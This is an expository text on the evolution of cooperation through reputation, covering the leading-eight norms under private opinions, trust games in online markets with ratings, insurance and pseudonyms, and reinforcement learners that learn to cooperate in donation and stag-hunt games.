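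Occasional invasions by defectors can protect cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund analyse a version with two rounds per generation, in which everybody is both donor and recipient in each round. With the example payoffs, defectors fail at once if more than 67 per cent of agents are discriminators, and take over if fewer than 50 per cent are. Between those figures, defectors at first replace unconditional cooperators. But discriminators lose less because they refuse known defectors in the second round, so their share grows until the defectors die out, and it ends higher than it was before the invasion. Frequent invasions keep raising the share of discriminators in this way, so defectors win only if they appear so rarely that the share has time to drift from above 67 per cent to below 50 per cent.

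Small errors have a similar effect under the leading eight, as long as everybody agrees about them. Under simple standing with ε = 0.05, about 5 per cent of agents are in bad standing at any time because their attempts to help failed. Discriminators refuse to help these agents, which saves them about 0.05 per turn as donor compared with unconditional cooperators. This small advantage replaces neutral drift with selection in favour of discriminators.

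### One mistake, two opinions

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. In the standard model, a single observer watches each encounter and tells the rest, who believe the report even when it is wrong. Nowak and Sigmund already suspected that rules like Sugden's would be fragile without this agreement, since someone seen refusing to help may have cheated a good partner or punished a bad one.

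Under stern judging, one mistake can lead to further disagreements even if nobody makes another. Suppose everyone starts in good standing and watches every encounter. Carl helps a partner, but Alice mistakes this for a refusal, so she alone thinks Carl is bad. If Carl next helps someone Alice considers good, she changes her mind and the disagreement ends. But if Dan helps Carl first, Alice lowers her opinion of Dan too, because stern judging treats helping a bad person as bad, while everyone else approves of what he did. Or if Alice meets Carl first and refuses to help him, she thinks she acted correctly, but everyone else sees her refuse a good person and lowers her standing. In both cases, people see the same act and apply the same rule, but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about Carl.

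The process can end with two hostile camps. Members of each camp consider one another good and the other camp bad. This can happen under a rule that approves of helping good people and refusing bad ones, and disapproves of the reverse. When someone helps a member of her own camp or refuses an outsider, her camp approves and the other camp disapproves, which confirms what both already believed. *Instability of group formation through indirect reciprocity under imperfect information and* (2016) reports an analytical proof that two such groups form under this rule, which it calls Kandori, in a population of any size. Its own simulations produced many exclusive groups under L8, known as judging. According to *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025), judging leads to less cooperation than any other rule in the leading eight.

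### How much cooperation survives

Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight rules in simulations with private opinions, where each agent kept its own list of who was good and who was bad. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor did, and every other agent observed it with probability 0.9. Each agent that learned of an act independently misperceived it 5 per cent of the time. The populations had 50 members, with b = 5 and c = 1. In each simulation, the available strategies were one of the leading eight, always helping and always refusing. Agents tended to copy others with higher payoffs, and very occasionally switched to a random strategy. The table gives the percentage of the time that agents used each strategy in the long run.

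| Rule | Follow the rule | Always help | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0 | 4.3 | 65.8 |
| L2, consistent standing | 89.1 | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 99.4 |
| L4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| L5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| L6, stern judging | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| L7, staying | 24.4 | 5.5 | 70.1 |
| L8, judging | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

L3 to L6 fail because a bad agent can become good under these rules by refusing to help another bad agent, and defectors meet each other often when they are common. In a population with equal numbers of all three strategies, followers of L3 and L4 considered 31 per cent of defectors good, compared with 42 per cent for L5 and 50 per cent for stern judging (L6). Opinions under stern judging had become random, so defectors were as likely as anyone else to be considered good.

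The 50 per cent for L8 is not a success either, because its followers end up thinking that everybody is bad, so they help nobody and do exactly as well as defectors. Under L1 and L7, the population goes through the cycle that Nowak and Sigmund found, from discriminators to unconditional cooperators to defectors and back, and defectors prevail most of the time.

Only consistent standing persists, and even then the average cooperation rate rarely exceeds 65 per cent. Its followers always recover from a single disagreement, but they can take so long that new errors occur first. When everyone follows it and observes every act, cooperation falls below 70 per cent once the error rate exceeds 5 per cent. A larger benefit from help does not solve the problem, because unconditional cooperators can then invade. Hilbe and colleagues also found that variants of consistent standing that differ in a single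 judgement or action may displace it.

Alice's mistake about Carl suggests why some rules recover from mistakes faster. She turned against Dan only because stern judging treats helping a bad person as bad, and under simple standing she would have kept her good opinion of him. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which replaces good and bad with a continuous scale, identifies the reputation given to a good donor who helps a bad recipient as the key factor in recovery speed. Judging that donor leniently stops a mistake from spreading to third parties. But it also lets unconditional cooperators keep good reputations, so the judgment that is best for recovery is not the best for keeping discriminators in the majority.

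Agents' accuracy in judging one another may also erode. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) treats error as partly a personal trait, since some people pay more attention than others. Once the population's error rate passes a threshold, agents who judge more carelessly than the rest earn more, and the norm breaks down. This happens because careful observation is of little use to an agent whose neighbours judge it almost at random.

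### Getting observers to agree

If opinions are completely independent, a donor who thinks her partner is bad has no reason to expect observers to agree, so refusing him will hurt her reputation just as much as if she thought him good. She should help everybody if the damage is greater than c and nobody if it is less. Discriminating is not best in either case, so private opinions bring back the original defect of image scoring, even for rules designed to remove it. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), which reports experiments on learning agents, cites a general result that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are statistically independent. Real opinions usually lie somewhere between independence and full agreement, and *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) addresses the effect of synchronizing them.

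Gossip is the most familiar way for observers to reach agreement. If two observers independently misread 5 per cent of acts, they disagree about 9.5 per cent of them. If both adopt one observer's report, they never disagree, but they are still wrong 5 per cent of the time. If three observers share their reports and adopt the majority view, the error rate falls to about 0.7 per cent. Wu mentions work by Kawakatsu and colleagues on how much gossip a population needs before it agrees enough to stabilise cooperation.

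But gossip is not necessarily honest, as Takács (2021) points out. With q = 1 and the running payoffs, a false report that everybody believes lowers its victim's payoff by 3 on average, whereas a private misjudgement affects him only if he needs help from the person who made it. According to a University of Zurich summary of research by Cavaliere and colleagues (2024), relying mainly on private experience reduced polarisation and invasions by defectors, but also limited cooperation. Populations were stable and prosperous only when agents combined their own experience with friends' recommendations.

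*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* applies an alternative, generosity, to reputations, but it has not kept the leading eight from failing. Occasional forgiveness works well when the same two players meet repeatedly. It may be less effective with reputations because observers who forgive independently create new disagreements. Suppose two observers agree that somebody is a cheat, and each independently forgives him at random 10 per cent of the time. They will then disagree about him 18 per cent of the time.

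Reputations with many grades do better than those with only two, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*. If scores run from −5 to 5 and agents help anyone at zero or above, one misread act lowers a reliable helper from 5 to 4, and others still help him. With only two grades, the same error changes his reputation from good to bad.

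Observers can get a similar benefit by looking at more than one act. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, note that most theory assumes scarce information, which makes agreement difficult without some mechanism to enforce it. They consider observers who have plentiful information and can combine several observations. Suppose each observer looks at two past acts and thinks badly of someone only if both look like refusals. If observers misperceive 5 per cent of acts, each wrongly condemns a constant helper once in 400 cases, compared with once in 20 when judging by one act. Two observers who never communicate disagree about this helper 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 9.5 per cent.

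With this kind of tolerance, observers miss about 10 per cent of constant defectors instead of 5 per cent, and a calculating agent can exploit it. If everyone else is a discriminator who follows this rule and perceives every act correctly, an agent earns the most by refusing to help one time in six. This earns her 2.08, compared with 2 for someone who always helps.

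## Choosing partners by their record

A discriminator in the donation game decides only how to treat the partner she happens to meet. A buyer in a market can also refuse a seller with a poor record and buy from one with a better record. The exploiter then loses the sale, and an honest seller gains a customer.

Schliffke's first movers recognised some partners but could not look for others. We can extend his equations to see how much that freedom adds. Suppose a share λ of buyers can see every seller's record. Those who meet an exploiter keep looking until they find an honest seller, who can serve any number of customers. If x is the honest share of sellers, each honest seller now gets λ/x informed customers instead of λ. When x is above s/r, his advantage is

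D = (λ/x)(r − s) − (1 − λ)(1 − r).

With s = 0.33, r = 0.66 and λ = 0.4, D is zero at x = 0.65, so 65 per cent of sellers are honest at equilibrium instead of 50 per cent. The share rises to 97 per cent at λ = 0.5. Honest sellers still take over completely only if λ is above 0.51, because once exploiters are rare, honest sellers have hardly any customers to win from them.

Refusing to deal with an exploiter is more effective than leaving him after a bad deal. He loses nothing when a partner leaves if he can find another immediately, and he can do that as long as the next partner doesn't know why the last one left.

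### Trust without records

In *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020) simulated a population without reputations. In their version of the trust game, the first mover has one unit and can send a fixed part of it, which triples before the second mover receives it. A trustworthy second mover returns a fixed fraction of the tripled sum, and an exploitative one keeps it all. Each of the 500 agents has a strategy for each role and tends to copy agents who have earned more.

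Trust disappeared at every combination of sum sent and fraction returned. When first movers sent everything and honest second movers returned half, it was gone by the time each agent had had about 40 chances to change its habits. Trustworthiness partly survived, although it benefits nobody once trust has gone. About 15 per cent of agents were still trustworthy when first movers had sent everything, and about half were when the sum sent was very small. This is probably because exploiters earn more only while somebody still trusts them, and their extra earnings in that time are smaller if the sums are small.

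Restricting agents to fixed neighbours made little difference on regular grids and random networks. Trust could survive on a network where a few agents have very many links, but only if the sums were small and agents compared total payoffs instead of payoffs per link. This seems weak evidence that networks make trust worthwhile. In one case where both trust and trustworthiness survived, first movers lost money even with honest partners, who returned only 0.09 for every 0.1 sent. Well-connected agents play more games and so collect larger totals, which probably explains more of the result than any benefit from trusting.

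Larger groups don't solve the problem either. Lim and Masuda (2023, *To Trust or Not to Trust*) modeled several investors dealing with several trustees at once and found that investment died out unless an institution paid rewards. They later found (2024, *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*) that trust also fails in well-mixed populations when agents alternate between the roles of investor and trustee.

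The rewards in the 2023 model are a useful measure of what a reputation has to achieve. Let ρ be the gain of a trustee (the second mover) from an honest deal as a fraction of his gain from cheating, both compared with no deal. In the running example, ρ = 0.33/0.67 = 0.49. If there are as many investors as trustees and investments add up, all investors end up investing and all trustees end up honouring trust when the reward for trustworthy trustees exceeds 1 − ρ, the extra gain from cheating on the same scale. At ρ = 0.6 the reward must be above 0.4. A reward of 0.2 leaves the population circling around a mix in which half the investors invest and 62.5 per cent of trustees are trustworthy. Rewarding investors instead can make all of them invest, but then all the trustees cheat. A visible record can replace the reward to trustees if it brings honest ones enough extra business.

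### Buyers who see a seller's mark

Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game*, model a market in which buyers and sellers never swap roles. Sellers either always deliver or never do. Each seller has a public mark, good or bad, and buyers have four strategies:

- buy from everybody;
- buy only from sellers with good marks;
- buy only from sellers with bad marks;
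- buy from nobody.

Buyers do the opposite of what they intend with probability ε. After each purchase, some buyers give the seller a good mark for delivering and a bad one for cheating, and everyone sees the new mark immediately. Other buyers give a good mark whether or not the seller delivers. All buyers occasionally enter the wrong mark.

This is image scoring, which failed in the donation game because refusing to help a cheat gave the refuser a bad reputation. Here only sellers have marks, so a buyer can refuse a cheat without getting a bad reputation.

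Suppose that everybody rates, all marks are correct, and every buyer wants only sellers with good marks. An honest seller keeps his good mark and sells with probability 1 − ε, so he gains ρ(1 − ε) per encounter. A cheat gets a bad mark after his first sale and then sells only when a buyer slips, which gains him ε. Honesty therefore pays if

ρ > ε/(1 − ε).

If buyers slip 10 per cent of the time, ρ only has to be above 0.11 for honesty to pay. At ρ = 0.49, honesty pays as long as buyers slip less than 33 per cent of the time, which is also the limit in Schliffke's model when every partner is known.

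Discriminating buyers end up coexisting with unconditional buyers, who ignore sellers' marks. When nearly all sellers deliver, most bad marks are mistakes, so unconditional buyers make good purchases that discriminators miss. Unconditional buyers therefore spread until honest sellers and cheats earn the same. With ε = 0.1 and almost perfectly accurate marks, they make up 43 per cent of buyers at ρ = 0.49 and 78 per cent at ρ = 0.8. If everyone rates and 2 per cent of marks are wrong, 98 per cent of sellers are honest, whatever the value of ρ.

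Masuda and Nakamura prove that the population returns to this mix after a small disturbance, whereas the shares of informed and uninformed agents in Güth and colleagues' model kept cycling. The difference is that each purchase in Masuda and Nakamura's model also updates a record, so buyers' choices affect how much a mark is worth.

The minimum share of buyers who must rate depends strongly on the temptation to cheat. When ε = 0.1 and 2 per cent of marks are wrong, Masuda and Nakamura put it at 60 per cent for ρ = 0.2 and 3.8 per cent for ρ = 0.8. Their formula gives about 16 per cent for ρ = 0.49.

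However, a market without trade is also always stable. If nearly all buyers refuse everybody, the few sales happen by mistake, equally often with honest sellers and cheats. Cheats earn more from each of these sales, so honest sellers die out and buyers do better to keep refusing. In simulations from random starting points, populations always reached either this outcome or the one with trade, and more reached trade when ρ was higher or more buyers left ratings.

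The model probably understates the benefit of honesty, since a disappointed buyer never tries another seller. But it is too optimistic in assuming that sellers never change their behaviour. Masuda and Nakamura contrast their result with an earlier model of cleaner fish by Johnstone and Bshary, in which the trustee builds a good reputation and then uses it to exploit a client.

### Investors who sometimes know

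Manapat, Nowak and Rand (2013), in *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust*, consider investors who only sometimes know about a trustee before dealing with him. The investor has one unit. If she transfers it, it is multiplied by a factor b, and the trustee chooses what fraction to return.

A simplified version with b = 3 shows why the amount of information matters. Suppose honest trustees return half of the 3 units, cheats return nothing, and a share q of investors can tell them apart. If uninformed investors invest, an honest trustee keeps 1.5 from every investor, while a cheat keeps 3 from each uninformed investor and gets nothing from the rest. Honesty therefore earns more than cheating only if 1.5 exceeds 3(1 − q), which requires more than half of investors to be informed. An uninformed investor gains on average from investing if more than two thirds of trustees are honest.

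Suppose only 20 per cent of investors are informed and the others change their habits gradually. While few uninformed investors invest, honest trustees earn more because they get the informed investors' business. Once more than two thirds of trustees are honest, investing without information becomes profitable and spreads. But when more than a quarter of uninformed investors invest, cheats earn more than honest trustees. Honesty then declines, followed by trust. This matches ProSocial World's (2013) account of work by Manapat and colleagues, in which trustworthiness changes before trust does and cycles are inevitable if too little information is available. Schliffke's first movers avoid these cycles because they adjust immediately to the mix of types.

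In *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution of Trust*, Manapat and Rand (2012) found that trust can evolve even when investors' information is late or inconsistent.

If informed investors can also choose between trustees, honesty alone may not be enough to attract them. An investor who knows that one trustee returns 50 per cent and another returns 60 per cent will pick the second. The second trustee keeps 1.2 instead of the 1.5 he would keep by returning 50 per cent, but the first gets nothing from her. This competition raises informed investors' returns, but it doesn't help an uninformed investor who meets a cheat.

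### Why sellers remain different

In McNamara and colleagues' model, some first movers check a partner's record and accept those who honoured trust at least a minimum number of times. The rest either accept everybody or reject everybody. Checking is worthwhile only while second movers differ in how often they honour trust.

When first movers could see only one past decision, any useful variation among second movers had to come from mutation. If mutation was rare, second movers were so alike that looking was not worth the money, and the most common type never honoured trust. Frequent mutation made looking worthwhile, and second movers became more trustworthy.

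If first movers can see two of a partner's past decisions, selection can maintain differences among second movers by favouring those who never or almost always honour trust over those in between. McNamara and colleagues use s = 0.56 and r = 0.77 in one example. With these values, suppose 48 per cent of first movers accept everybody and 52 per cent accept only a partner who honoured trust both times. A second mover who never honours trust then earns 0.77 on average, as does one who honours it 96 per cent of the time. One who honours it half the time earns 0.76, because he fails three out of four checks and earns less from first movers who don't check than someone who never honours trust.

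When agents could see more past decisions, split populations and populations that never settled both became more common. In one unsettled population, reliable second movers encouraged first movers to accept everybody, which favoured cheats. First movers responded by rejecting everybody, and then the second movers who could pass a check recovered.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they keep the number of visible decisions fixed, although in reality a second mover whom nobody trusts has no recent decisions to show. Masuda and Nakamura's model includes this effect. A seller's mark cannot change until somebody buys from him, so if every buyer goes by the marks but errs 10 per cent of the time, an honest seller with an undeserved bad mark waits ten encounters on average for a sale. Buyers who ignore marks shorten this wait.

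### Who pays for the records

In Masuda and Nakamura's model, raters receive no reward and their number is fixed. In reality, rating takes effort and mostly benefits other buyers, so people may stop doing it. Trade in the model collapses when there are too few raters. Masuda and Nakamura mention two remedies: rewarding raters or denying records to buyers who do not rate.

Güth and Kliemt had imagined a service called Big Brother, similar to the second remedy. Its members must prove their identity, pay for each enquiry and report how each deal went. The service cannot investigate deals, so it compares the two parties' reports. If the reports agree on a result, it records that result. If they conflict, it normally records a failed deal for both parties. But if one party has reported against itself, it leaves both records unchanged, since that party is probably honest. Members who don't report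 also lose standing.

This rule harms a cheated buyer's record as well as the cheat's, but it can still distinguish honest members from dishonest ones. Suppose deals between honest and dishonest members always end in dispute, while dishonest members vouch for each other. If 70 per cent of members are honest, an honest member's deals succeed 70 per cent of the time and a dishonest member's 30 per cent. If only 40 per cent are honest, the dishonest members have the better records. This is consistent with a simulation that Kliemt and two colleagues ran in 1996, in which good conduct displaced bad when more than half the members were trustworthy and truthful. The researchers lacked the computing power to check whether the result lasted.

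A paid service of this kind can survive because records are worth buying whenever both types are common. But the service may profit more from a less honest market. In the running example, the market settles where a first mover's gain from checking, 0.33(1 − x), equals the fee. At a fee of 0.033, 90 per cent of second movers are honest, but at a fee of 0.15 only 55 per cent are. Since 51 per cent of first movers pay for a check in either case, the service earns about four and a half times as much at the higher fee. A marketplace that takes a commission on every sale has more reason to make records cheap.

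eBay, as Güth and Kliemt described it in 2004, published its records for free. It did not penalise people for failing to report, and traders could easily change their identity. They attributed its early success to community feeling, which led people to trade honestly and leave feedback without being paid for it. They doubted that this would last as the site grew, and expected eBay to need stronger protection against cheats.

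A rule that forgives occasional failures, to allow for things like lost parcels, also gives sellers with good records room to cheat. Suppose buyers accept any seller with at least 95 per cent good reports. A seller with 1,000 good reports and no bad ones can cheat 52 times before he drops below that level. A seller at exactly 95 per cent would drop below it if he cheated once, so he may be the safer choice for the next deal even though his record is worse. If buyers and sellers can both see the exact record, sellers can work out how much cheating they can get away with.

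Insurance is another way to protect buyers. In the published version of their eBay analysis, *An Evolutionary Analysis of Buyer Insurance and Seller Reputation in Online Markets*, Güth, Mengel and Ockenfels (2007) conclude that insurance can crowd out trust and trustworthiness and can also affect which equilibrium a market reaches.

The crowding out could happen because insured buyers have less reason to look at records. Suppose a check costs 0.06 and an insurer pays cheated buyers 0.2. A check that reveals an exploiter then saves a buyer 0.13 instead of 0.33, so the honest share of sellers settles at 54 per cent instead of 82 per cent. If the insurer pays 0.3, a check always costs more than it saves, so buyers trust everybody and exploiters spread until only about 8 per cent of sellers are honest. These figures leave out the cost of the insurance, which rises as the honest share falls.

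### Escaping a bad record

A bad record deters sellers from cheating only if they can't discard it, and on many websites they can by opening a new account. If buyers in Masuda and Nakamura's market treated new sellers as favorably as established ones, cheats could always have a good mark by opening new accounts. They would sell as often as honest sellers and earn more from each sale, so honest sellers would die out.

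In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied players who can escape a bad reputation by changing their names. They found that a large degree of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from players who have already established good reputations, because a cheat who changes his name then has to go through this treatment again.

In the trust game, the dues could be a number of encounters in which buyers, who move first, decline to trust a new name. A seller with a good record gains 1 − r = 0.34 by cheating once instead of honouring trust. If he then takes a new name, he loses 0.33 in each encounter until buyers trust him, because he gets s = 0.33 instead of r = 0.66. Deterring him takes two such encounters, since the loss from one is slightly less than the gain from cheating. The table compares a seller who repeatedly cheats and changes his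 name with an established honest seller.

| Encounters before buyers trust a new name | Average payoff from cheating and starting again | Established honest seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Honest newcomers have to wait as well. A seller who expects 20 encounters in his career loses 10 per cent of his possible gains from trade to two refusals, and one who expects five loses 40 per cent.

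Buyers could instead trust newcomers immediately, with the market charging more than 0.34 for each new name. No trade is lost to waiting, and the market can spend the fee on something useful. But a seller who wants to make only one sale gains 0.33 from it, so she will not pay 0.35 to enter. Fees therefore keep out occasional sellers, even if they are honest.

Both solutions impose a greater burden when stakes vary. A seller who cheats in a deal ten times the usual size gains 3.4. To deter him, buyers would have to refuse a new name in 11 ordinary encounters, or the market would have to charge him more than he gains from ten ordinary honest deals. Neither deters a seller who plans to leave the market for good after the big deal.

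Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population whose members meet at random, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one that requires dues from newcomers. A community therefore cannot do much better by welcoming newcomers and punishing only known cheats. The proof assumes that players have finite lives, can change their names, and always have a small chance of making mistakes. If nobody made mistakes, a community might trust newcomers while threatening to distrust all of them after the first fraud, but mistakes would soon force it to carry out the threat.

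When sellers can easily take new names, they will keep a name only if its record is at least as good as a blank one, so buyers may see very few bad records even where cheating is common. A long good record is still informative, because a cheat cannot get one just by opening an account. Güth and Kliemt are convinced by Toshio Yamagishi's argument that positive reputations may work better than negative ones in an open system over the long run.

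Honest newcomers can still enter a market that treats new names with the same suspicion as bad records, if some buyers ignore records. In Masuda and Nakamura's market with ρ = 0.49, ε = 0.1 and accurate marks, so many buyers ignore marks that a seller with a bad mark still makes a sale in 44 per cent of encounters. An honest newcomer who started with a bad mark would make his first sale after two or three encounters on average, and would then have a good mark. A cheat would gain nothing by changing his name, since he would start with another bad mark.

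A market can also limit each person to one name by checking identities. This stops people from starting over under a new name without making newcomers wait or pay, but members give up some privacy, and somebody has to do the checking. The market also has to stop members from selling their names.

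## Agents that learn by reinforcement

In most of the models so far, good conduct spreads only if agents that practise it get higher payoffs than others. An agent that learns by reinforcement instead changes its own behaviour by repeating actions that were rewarded. Reputation is harder for such an agent to handle, because it has to discover that helping on one occasion led a stranger to help it on the next. Selection doesn't require this discovery, since it acts on total payoffs, which already include the later benefits of a good reputation.

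### The table a learner keeps

Q-learning is a simple method that can take such later effects into account, and Geng and colleagues apply it to the donation game with reputations. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents decide at the same time whether to help each other. Each agent knows whether its own reputation is good or bad. It sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes the partner's reputation is good. An agent can therefore face four situations, with up to two actions in each, so it keeps a table of at most eight numbers. Each number, called a Q-value, estimates the agent's total earnings if it takes that action now and the actions that look best afterwards. Later earnings count for less, with a weight of γ for the next meeting, γ² for the one after, and so on.

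After a meeting, the agent corrects the number for the action it took:

new value = old value + α[payoff + γ × (highest value in the next situation) − old value].

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually chooses the action with the higher value, but with probability η it picks at random, because otherwise it might never learn that the other action is better.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.1, and a new agent's table contains only zeros. If the agent helps a partner who also helps, it earns 2, and the value of helping rises to 0.2. If it refuses such a partner, it earns 3, and the value of refusing rises to 0.3. Refusing looks better at this stage because the table does not yet assign different values to good and bad reputations. These values differ only after the agent has spent some meetings with a bad reputation and its partners have refused it. The update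 then passes the lower value of having a bad reputation back to the refusals that led to it.

In actor–critic learning, another common method, the agent adjusts the probability of each action directly. Geng and colleagues show that if this adjustment is slow, the probabilities follow an equation like the replicator equation, in which one agent's actions take the place of a population's types. The conditions for stable cooperation are the same under both methods when exploration is rare.

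### When a good name repays its cost

Suppose that reputations follow image scoring and everybody is a discriminator in good standing. With γ = 0.9, a learner that always helps earns 2 per meeting, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If it refuses once, it earns 3 now but has a bad reputation at the next meeting, where its expected payoff is only 3(1 − q) − 1. Helping there restores its good reputation, and its discounted total is 21 − 2.7q.

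| Chance that a partner sees the reputation (q) | Value of helping | Value of refusing once | What the learner comes to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18.30 | Helps |
| 0.5 | 20 | 19.65 | Helps |
| 0.37 | 20 | 20.00 | Nearly indifferent |
| 0.2 | 20 | 20.46 | Refuses |

Geng and colleagues find that discriminators are stable exactly when γq exceeds c/b. In the running example, q must exceed about 0.37, compared with 0.33 under selection. The threshold is higher because a refusal saves 1 immediately, while the resulting loss of 3 comes one meeting later. With γ = 0.5, q must exceed 0.67. A learner with γ below one third never benefits from protecting its reputation, however visible that reputation is. The designer normally chooses γ, and so partly decides whether reputation can keep the learner cooperating.

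Geng and colleagues obtain this result under an important restriction: their learners must refuse every partner whose observed reputation is bad, and learn only how to treat the others. Image scoring penalises refusing anyone, even a cheat, so whenever γqb exceeds c, a learner that was free to choose would do better to help cheats too. If all learners did this, a bad reputation would have no consequences, and they would learn to refuse everybody.

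A similar problem affects learners who keep meeting the same partner. Tit-for-tat is never stable among them, because the best reply to it is always to help if γ exceeds c/b and never to help otherwise. Helping after both players made the same choice and refusing after they made different ones, however, is stable under rare exploration if γ exceeds c/(b − c), which is 0.5 in the running example.

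Under the leading eight, learners don't need a ban on helping cheats, because a good donor keeps her good reputation when she justifiably refuses to help. Geng and colleagues find that as q approaches 1 and exploration becomes rare, all eight rules are stable if and only if γ exceeds c/b, which is one third here. In their simulations, learners who started by refusing to help anyone could reach each of the eight.

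Learners seem less prone than evolving populations to neutral drift towards unconditional help, because each learner keeps a separate entry for how to treat partners in bad standing. Other agents occasionally refuse help at random and fall into bad standing, and a learner who meets one can check that refusing is still the better action. If all exploration stops, the entry doesn't change.

However, these conditions assume that each agent has a single public reputation that all observers interpret in the same way. When opinions were private in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, consistent standing did far better than stern judging. The condition γ > c/b is the same for both rules, so it can't show which would survive if learners disagreed about reputations.

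### Cooperation from too little exploration

Two learners can also appear to cooperate in the plain donation game, with no reputations and no memory of earlier meetings. Refusing to donate always gives a payoff exactly 1 higher than donating, whatever the partner does and however much either learner explores. Geng and colleagues attribute the apparent cooperation to the two values in a learner's table changing at different speeds.

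Suppose both learners start with the same fairly high values and both help. They seldom refuse, so they rarely update their estimates for refusing. When one does refuse at random, it usually earns 3, and its estimate for refusing slowly rises until it passes its estimate for helping. Both learners then refuse regularly, earn close to nothing, and quickly lower their estimates for refusing. Their estimates for helping have hardly changed, so they go back to helping.

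This balance exists only if

η < 1 − √(c/b),

which is about 0.42 in the running example. Their formula for the share of time in which helping is the preferred action gives the following figures.

| Exploration rate η | Share of time in which both learners prefer to help |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 97.0% |
| 0.3 | 84.6% |
| 0.4 | 66.7% |
| above 0.42 | The balance no longer exists |

Learners that start with low expectations settle on mutual refusal even when η is small. The calculation also assumes that the two learners' tables remain identical, so that both change their choices at the same time. A third agent that joined them and always refused would do better than either learner.

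High cooperation rates among learners are therefore weak evidence that a reputation system works. An experimenter can test whether it does by hiding the reputations or raising η, then checking whether cooperation continues. The second test needs some care because heavy exploration also makes reputations less informative.

Learners can genuinely cooperate without reputations if their environment responds to how they act. Geng and colleagues study a game in which both players move to a degraded state, where help is worth less, if either refuses to help. Mutual help returns them to the good state. If help is worth 3 in the good state and 1 in the degraded state, unconditional helping is stable when γ exceeds 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. Each learner then helps because refusing would lower its own later payoffs, even though it knows nothing about its partner.

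### Getting out of mutual refusal

Learners may never learn to cooperate, even if cooperation would be stable once they had learned it. If everyone refuses to help and exploration is rare, a good reputation brings almost no benefit, and a learner that tries helping only lowers its own reward. Mutual refusal is then stable too, and a population of selfish, untrained learners might be expected to end up there.

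Geng and colleagues argue that learners who don't help can start helping by chance. Each learner updates its tables after a batch of B interactions, using the average result. In a small batch, helping may look profitable because a few partners helped at random. The noise in each update is proportional to 1/√B, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise.

They calculate the effect of batch size, B, for a simpler game, the stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing what the other does. Two players who cooperate get 4 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one cooperates, he gets 0 and his partner gets 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and very rare exploration, the rate at which learners leave mutual defection falls roughly as e^(−0.625B), so adding eight interactions to the batch cuts that rate by a factor of about 150. The rate at which they leave mutual cooperation falls as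 e^(−40B), so they almost never return to defection. In simulations that began with everyone defecting, smaller batches led to cooperation sooner.

These rates do not apply directly to the donation game with reputations, and Geng and colleagues give no such formula for it. In a simulation they report, 100 learners started with tables that favoured refusal and moved to discriminating (b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9, γ = 0.999, batches of 64).

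Geng and colleagues attribute this escape to noise as well, but the design probably helped. Exploration started at 1, so the learners at first chose at random whether to help good partners, but they always had to refuse bad ones. Good partners therefore received help half the time and recognised bad partners never did, which made a good reputation worth about 0.999 × 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, while helping reduced the helper's payoff by only 1. By the same calculation, universal refusal does not become stable in this set-up until exploration falls below about 0.44, and by then the learners may already have learned to help good partners.

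Learners can also choose between whole strategies instead of single actions. Geng and colleagues gave them 100 strategies for repeated meetings with the same partner. Each strategy set one probability of helping after the partner helped and another after the partner refused. Starting from an even mix of strategies, the learners mostly refused to help at first, then moved to tit-for-tat and later to a more generous version of it. They then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional help and the reverse of tit-for-tat, but cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent. Nowak and Sigmund's populations also cycled through unconditional help, but each cycle allowed defectors to return.

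### Choosing partners, and rewards added by hand

Earlier work on learning agents relied mainly on simulations. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) let selfish learning agents choose their partners. The agents learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with others.

The trust game shows how partner choice can teach honesty to a learner without a conscience. Suppose that nobody ever again chooses a second mover who has exploited someone, so that he gets s in every later round. Honouring trust is worth r/(1 − γ) to him, and exploiting it is worth 1 + γs/(1 − γ). He does better to honour trust if

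γ > (1 − r)/(1 − s),

which is 0.51 with the usual payoffs. This is the same fraction as λ*, the share of known partners that lets trustworthy types take over in Schliffke's model, but here it weighs the exploiter's gain today against the business he loses later. If former victims are the only ones who avoid him, he loses much less, and a selfish learner has to be more patient before honesty pays.

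Anastassacos and colleagues studied reputation in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), Q-learners with public reputations began to cooperate in these experiments only if the population also contained agents with fixed strategies or if the learners received an "introspective" bonus. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward with this bonus as a weighted sum of the learner's own payoff and the payoff it would get if its partner used the same strategy.

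Alger and Weibull gave this utility to *homo moralis*, so in the running example a weight above one third on the second part makes helping the best choice even if nobody can see it. The bonus can therefore produce cooperation on its own, and an experiment needs a comparison without reputations to separate the two effects.

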